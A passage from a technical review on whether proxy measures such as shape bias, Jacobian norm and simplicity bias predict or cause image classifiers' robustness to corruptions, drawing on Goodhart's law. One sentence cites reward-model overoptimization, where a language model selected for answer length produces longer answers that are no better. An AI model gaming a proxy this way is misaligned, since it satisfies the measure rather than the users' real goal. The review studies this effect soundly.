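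Rankings become less reliable when the model set also includes networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. Mintun and colleagues tested five such networks and found no consistent rise in error on the new corruptions. One of them, a small vision transformer, had an error of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on ImageNet-C̄, while the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had 41.0% and 48.3%. Their order reverses between the two benchmarks, so a proxy that gives each network a single value cannot rank them correctly on both.

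Similarity between the corruptions and the training images is one reason for the losses, but it explains the result for stylized images less well. These look unlike every corruption in either set, yet the gain from training on them still shrank by two-thirds. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training may help mostly with high-frequency corruptions, and the new benchmark has fewer of these. The benchmark's mix of frequencies is therefore probably another reason for the losses.

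Ten corruptions are also a small sample. Nearly all of AutoAugment's and Patch Gaussian's gains on ImageNet-C̄ come from two corruptions, a kind of noise and a checkerboard of blocked-out squares. Without these, their errors are 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the normally trained network. AugMix's average gain is 5.3 points, but its gains on individual corruptions range from −1.3 to 25.4. If the ten were a random sample of possible corruptions, the 95% interval for the average gain would be about −0.6 to 11.1. They are not a random sample, so this is only a rough guide, but the uncertainty is much larger than the variation from retraining the network, which has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Papers usually report only the variation from retraining.

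Current work on robust training often uses more than one benchmark. *Suppress and Diversify*, for example, reports separate results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C̄ and ImageNet-3DCC, and on corrupted images from ImageNetV2. Studies of proxy measures have been slower to do this. Gavrikov and Keuper included ImageNet-C̄ but averaged it with two other test sets, so their correlations cannot be used to tell whether a bias predicts robustness to the older corruptions but not the newer ones.

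### Corruptions that the model has already seen

Models trained on images from the web may be exposed to the test corruptions during training, even without augmentation. Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C, unlike their own LAION-C, no longer tests such models on unfamiliar images.

A search of the LAION collection for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions easily turned up matching pictures, so the training data contains some. The search doesn't show how common they are, but the mixture experiment with impulse noise suggests that a small share could be enough.

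Li and colleagues' second argument is that models do much better on ImageNet-C than on LAION-C. But difficulty is weak evidence that a corruption is unfamiliar, because a familiar corruption can also be hard if it destroys enough of the picture. They also set the highest severity of each new distortion so that either people or a particular vision transformer would do no better than guessing, which guarantees a hard test.

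The third piece of evidence is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and covariances of the features of two image collections. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. This evidence is the most direct of the three because it does not depend on any classifier's performance, but the features themselves came from a CLIP model. None of the evidence shows how much of a model's robustness comes from having seen the corruptions. Measuring that would require training two models on the same web images, with the corrupted images removed for one of them.

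Another of their experiments does show how large the effect of exposure to the distortions in training can be. They took a large transformer pretrained on LAION and trained it further on images with the six LAION-C distortions. Its average accuracy on the benchmark rose from 57% to 88%, while its clean accuracy on the benchmark's 16 broad classes fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. A proxy measured only on clean images would have to change considerably between the two versions of the network to predict the difference.

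A proxy validated only on ImageNet-C can therefore rank modern models in the wrong order. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the Kendall correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so the benchmarks order roughly one pair of models in six differently. Li and colleagues call this agreement moderate. Including weak models would probably raise it, for the same reason that AlexNet and the VGGs improved the clustering proxy's results.

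LAION-C has only six distortions, so its average also depends on which ones it includes. Two of them cover parts of the object, one with geometric shapes and the other with small pieces of other photographs. The larger of two BEiT-v2 transformers classifies 11.8% of images correctly with the shapes and 43.8% with the photographs, while a CLIP-pretrained transformer of similar size gets 55.4% and 22.4%. At the highest severity, the pieces of photographs cover about 92% of the object, and some models are still more accurate than people, apparently because they use what remains of the background. On this distortion, a proxy for reliance on the background could therefore look like a proxy for robustness.

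Clean accuracy is a hard proxy to beat even on LAION-C. Li and colleagues list both ImageNet and LAION-C accuracy for 16 image classifiers, and the two correlate at 0.95. The list excludes AlexNet but ranges from older convolutional networks to very large transformers. Among the ten classifiers with more than 85% clean accuracy, the correlation is still 0.90. Several of those ten are related models, so that figure is less certain than it looks, but a new proxy that reached a correlation of 0.9 on this benchmark would have done no better than clean accuracy.

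## Does changing the proxy change the robustness?

A proxy that ranks existing networks well can still fail as a training target. Ranking only requires the proxy to correlate with robustness, but a developer who trains a network to have more shape bias or smaller gradients assumes that the property itself produces robustness.

### What can lie behind a correlation

A proxy and robustness can rise together for several reasons:

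- The proxy causes robustness. If small gradients keep a network's scores steady under noise, shrinking the gradients relative to the margin should raise accuracy under noise.
- Robustness causes the proxy. A network that tolerates unusual pictures may also do well on white outlines against black, which one test of shape uses. Practising on outlines could raise that test score without helping in fog.
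- A third factor causes both. Some data augmentations make texture less useful and also make a network more tolerant of noise, so shape bias and robustness rise together even if neither affects the other.

A small model shows how misleading a third factor can be. Let $A$ be the strength of the augmentation, with variance 1, and let the proxy $M$ and the robustness $R$ be

$$M=A+e_M,\qquad R=A+e_R,$$

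where the two errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between $M$ and $R$ is 0.8, and the fitted line predicts a gain of 0.8 in robustness for each unit of the proxy. But raising $M$ directly, with $A$ unchanged, does nothing to $R$.

If raising the proxy leaves robustness unchanged, the proxy is probably not a cause of robustness, but the experiment does not show whether the proxy depends on robustness or on augmentation. Varying the augmentation while keeping the proxy fixed would test the augmentation explanation. Raising robustness by some other method would show whether the proxy also rises.

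Researchers can't set shape bias directly, so they raise it by changing the training images or the loss, which also changes other properties of the model. Those other changes can improve robustness even if shape bias has no effect, or cancel a real benefit from shape bias.

### Selection weakens the proxy

Even a proxy linked to robustness by a sound mechanism becomes less informative when people select classifiers heavily for their scores on it. This is Goodhart's law, best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

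El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the true goal plus an independent error and ask how well the two still correlate among the top scorers. If both parts are normally distributed, the correlation among the selected networks is

$$\rho_{\text{sel}}=\frac{\rho s}{\sqrt{\rho^2s^2+1-\rho^2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation among all networks and $s$ is the standard deviation of the proxy among the selected ones, divided by its standard deviation among all.

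| Networks kept | Correlation if $\rho=0.7$ | Correlation if $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Top half by the proxy | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Top tenth | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Top hundredth | 0.29 | 0.54 |

Selecting networks by the proxy still improves robustness in this case, but by less than the proxy scores suggest. With a correlation of $\rho=0.7$, a network two standard deviations above average on the proxy should be about 1.4 standard deviations above average in robustness. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) calls this effect regressional. It occurs because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score.

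The outcome can be worse if large errors are common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the error has a heavier power-law tail than the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal becomes negative among the top scorers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on the goal. Robustness proxies can have such errors. Dividing all of a network's class scores by 1,000 shrinks its Jacobian norm a thousandfold without changing any prediction, so a search for the smallest norm would pick the rescaled network.

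Training on a proxy selects more strongly than choosing from a list of models, because the optimiser can adjust millions of weights to improve one number. It can reach networks unlike any in the original model set, where the old correlation may no longer hold. This is the extremal effect, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A causal effect occurs when the proxy and the goal share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model whose longer answers are better because they are more informative. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

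### Raising shape bias without changing style

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) asked whether networks trained on stylized photographs had become more robust because of shape bias or because of the varied styles. To find out, they used two methods of raising shape bias without stylizing the images.

One was training on edge maps. A separate network traced the edges in each photograph, and the researchers turned the result into a black-and-white drawing with no texture. The other, style randomization, acts inside the classifier. It rescales each feature map $X_i$, which has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, to random values:

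$$\hat X_i=\hat\sigma_i\,\frac{X_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}+\hat\mu_i,\qquad \hat\sigma_i\sim U(0.1,1),\quad \hat\mu_i\sim U(-1,1).$$

These statistics carry much of an image's style, so the network can no longer depend on them. In a network trained only on photographs, style randomization raised the number of shape-matching answers on 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 86.

The main experiments used ResNet-18 networks and 20 ImageNet classes. Except for those trained only on photographs, each network trained on one kind of altered image for 75 passes through the data, then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs for another 75. All reached about 87% clean accuracy, so clean accuracy cannot explain the differences between them. The table shows their answers to 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The shape bias column is calculated from the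 two columns before it.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

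Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 2.7 points. The most robust network was trained on blended images and gave only 22 shape answers.

Mummadi and colleagues describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs. It gave more shape answers, but by the usual ratio the stylized network has the stronger shape bias, 94% to 75%. A second test supports their ranking. When they cut images into a four-by-four grid and shuffled the pieces, the edge-map network classified 28% correctly and the stylized network 36%, so the edge-map network depended more on overall shape. By any of these measures, training on edge maps raised shape bias without raising robustness.

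The result also held for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and a ResNet-18 with different normalization. In all five setups, the edge-map network was 0.5 to 7 points less accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary one, while training on stylized photographs raised accuracy by 13 to 20 points.

The clearest test of style used DenseNet-121. Training on photographs blended with plain edge maps gave 65.0% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 62.7% for ordinary training and 79.0% for photographs blended with stylized edge maps. Stylized edge maps also did better with MobileNetV2, at 70.0% compared with 60.3% for plain ones.

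Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization works as a strong augmentation and that the extra shape bias is mostly a byproduct. Stylization varies the appearance of the training images widely but keeps them close enough to real photographs. Using styles from other photographs worked nearly as well as using styles from paintings.

The experiment shows that raising shape bias is not enough to improve robustness, but it does not rule out an effect of shape bias. The researchers froze the network's first layer after the first stage of training. In the edge-map networks, that layer was trained only on black-and-white drawings and its filters ignored colour, which could have reduced robustness and hidden a small benefit from shape. They also tested only the ImageNet-C corruptions. In later tests on ImageNet-C̄, stylized training kept only a third of its ImageNet-C gain, so the size of the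 style effect also depends on the benchmark.

In another experiment, they used blurred images to adjust only the scale and shift values in a trained network's normalization layers. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%. The convolutional filters did not change, so a proxy computed from them alone would have been the same before and after. The result suggests that an ordinary network already computes features that survive blur but gives them little weight. It is not evidence of robustness to new conditions, because the network was tuned on the same type of corruption used in the test.

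### Penalising the Jacobian norm

The case for a causal effect is better for the Jacobian norm, because the theory says which corruption a smaller norm should help with. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, added the squared norm to the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|J(x)\|_F^2,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the norm exactly takes one backward pass through the network for every class. Hoffman and colleagues instead estimated it from the gradient of a single random combination of the class scores, which made training on handwritten digits only about 1.3 times as expensive.

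On the digits, the penalty cut the norm from 32.9 to 1.1 and left clean accuracy at about 99%. The network was more accurate under white noise than networks trained with weight decay or dropout, which switches off random units during training. On CIFAR-10, the norm fell from 115.1 to 4.0 and clean accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%, but accuracy under white noise again improved.

Smaller scores alone could not have produced the gain under noise, so the margins must have grown relative to the gradients. This makes a causal effect plausible for white noise. Hoffman and colleagues chose $\lambda$ partly for its results on noisy digits, which favours the penalty in that test, but they did not retune it for CIFAR-10.

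The norm predicted accuracy poorly under a different kind of shift. When the digit networks were tested on digits from another collection, weight decay gave 83.3% accuracy with a norm of 4.6, while the Jacobian penalty gave 81.3% with a norm of 1.1.

On ImageNet, the penalty improved a ResNet-18's resistance to adversarial attacks but did not visibly improve its resistance to white noise at any of three strengths. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a network trained without the penalty may already be strong against such noise, but they trained only one network per setting and left the question open. White noise was the only random corruption they tested, so the experiments do not show whether a smaller norm helps with blur, fog or compression.

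### Two penalties meant to encourage shape

Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, changed the loss instead of the training images. Their frequency penalty applies to the first three convolutional layers of a ResNet-18. Each layer processes its input twice, once unchanged and once with the high frequencies filtered out, and the loss grows with the difference between the two outputs. Their contrastive penalty pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. They expected the contrastive penalty to favour shape, since members of a class often share a shape but differ in texture.

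The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C.

| Test | Ordinary | Frequency penalty | Contrastive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| All 19 corruptions | 68.3 | 68.6 | 69.1 |
| Four kinds of noise | 51.5 | 49.6 | 51.1 |
| Five kinds of blur | 70.9 | 72.8 | 71.7 |
| Fog | 70.8 | 68.8 | 71.4 |

Both gains on the 19 corruptions are under one point, and Ranabhat and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. The contrastive penalty raised accuracy more on clean images than on corrupted ones, so the robustness ratio fell slightly, from 0.806 to 0.802. The penalty's whole gain on corrupted images could come from better general accuracy.

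The frequency penalty lowered average accuracy under noise by 1.9 points, although the usual argument is that a network that depends less on fine detail should do better under noise. Nearly all of the loss came from impulse noise, and accuracy under the other three kinds hardly changed on average. Accuracy under blur improved, but the penalty explicitly trains the early layers to respond alike to sharp and blurred inputs, so the gain may come from training on something very like the test corruption.

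Ranabhat and colleagues left measuring shape bias to future work, so their results cannot show that shape bias improved robustness. They tested no corruptions outside CIFAR-10-C.

### Stronger and weaker simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to fit its training data with simple functions whose output changes smoothly. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) increased and decreased this bias in CLIP models and compared the effects on several kinds of test.

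For the two ResNet-based models, they replaced the usual activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smoother one. A parameter $\beta$ sets the smoothness, where 1 gives the original function and lower values give smoother ones. For a vision transformer, they scaled the weights in the normalization layers. They then trained each version further on CIFAR-10.

To check that these changes had the intended effect, they measured sensitivity to a frequency band by gradually mixing that band from one image into another and adding up the changes in a class score. Their measure of simplicity bias is the sensitivity to low frequencies divided by the sensitivity to high ones. The table shows the results for the smaller ResNet. The column for corrupted images averages over nine CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 3, and the column for new photographs averages over CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2,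 two later versions of the CIFAR-10 test set.

| $\beta$ | Simplicity bias | New photographs (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Strong adversarial attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 88.1 | 79.7 | 41.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 88.5 | 79.5 | 40.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 89.5 | 81.3 | 28.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 89.7 | 78.6 | 26.6 |

Performance on new photographs was best with the strongest simplicity bias in the table, on corrupted images with a moderate bias, and against attacks with the weakest. The transformer showed a similar pattern. Its unmodified version did best on corrupted images, while a weaker bias worked better against attacks and a stronger one worked better on new photographs. A developer who trained for maximum simplicity would therefore improve one kind of robustness but reduce another.

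The peak at $\beta=0.8$ is uncertain, since about half of its advantage over the original setting comes from impulse noise. The drop under shot noise is more consistent. In all three models, the strongest simplicity bias tested on corrupted images lowered accuracy under shot noise by 8 to 12 points compared with the original setting. With this bias, the models were less sensitive to high frequencies, which should have raised their accuracy according to the argument about fine detail.

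Each comparison starts from the same pretrained weights, which rules out many of the differences that complicate comparisons of published models. But a new activation function also affects how well those weights fit the rest of the network, so simplicity bias is not the only thing that changed. Chang and colleagues did not test corruptions outside CIFAR-10-C.

### Switching off internal pathways

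*Suppress and Diversify* reports a more direct intervention, on parts of a trained network. A pathway here is the computation that leads from the image to one feature map. The researchers scored each pathway $P$ in the first stage of a ResNet-18 by how much a corruption $h$ changes its output relative to the change in the image:

$$\text{instability}_h(P)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\text{size of } P(h(x))-P(x)}{\text{size of } h(x)-x}\right].$$

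In one experiment, researchers kept the more stable half of the pathways and set the others to zero, then did the reverse. In each case, they trained a new final layer on clean images. Networks with the more stable half lost less accuracy from clean to corrupted images across all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

This is good evidence that the stability of early features affects robustness, since both halves come from the same trained network. But the score uses the same corruption as the test, so it is not a proxy for unseen conditions. The outcome is also measured as a drop in accuracy, which can be small just because clean accuracy is low.

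The researchers then built a training method on this finding. During the first few passes through the data, the method compares early features of clean images with those of noisy, contrast-altered images, and keeps the most stable set of pathways. It then replaces the less stable half of that set with shuffled and flipped copies of the more stable half.

In the paper's results for 28 combinations of network and training recipe on full ImageNet, the method improved mCE on ImageNet-C every time, by an average of 3.3 points. On ImageNet-C̄, whose corruptions are unlike those in ImageNet-C, the average gain was only 0.7 points, and ten combinations got worse. Clean accuracy fell in 22 of the 28. Much of the benefit therefore seems specific to corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, which includes both noise and contrast changes.

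Selecting stable pathways may also be the less important part of the method. In one set of tests with a ResNet-18, selection alone raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 33.5%, and adding the altered copies raised it to 34.8%. Results for the full method ranged from 34.2% to 37.6% over eight random seeds, so a gain of 0.6 points could be due to chance. Accuracy fell to 30.6% when the method was applied up to the deepest stage tested.

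The researchers also varied the share of pathways they kept before filling the gaps with copies, which shows the effect of stricter selection on stability.

| Share of pathways kept | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 69.2 | 32.9 |
| 50% | 69.1 | 34.3 |
| 40% | 68.6 | 35.4 |
| 30% | 68.4 | 35.3 |
| 15% | 66.0 | 34.6 |
| 10% | 62.4 | 31.1 |
| 5% | 59.0 | 28.2 |

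Moderate selection helped, but keeping only the most stable 5% made the network less accurate on corrupted images than ordinary training did. This fits the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The likely reason is that copies of a few very stable pathways carry too little information to tell 1,000 classes apart.
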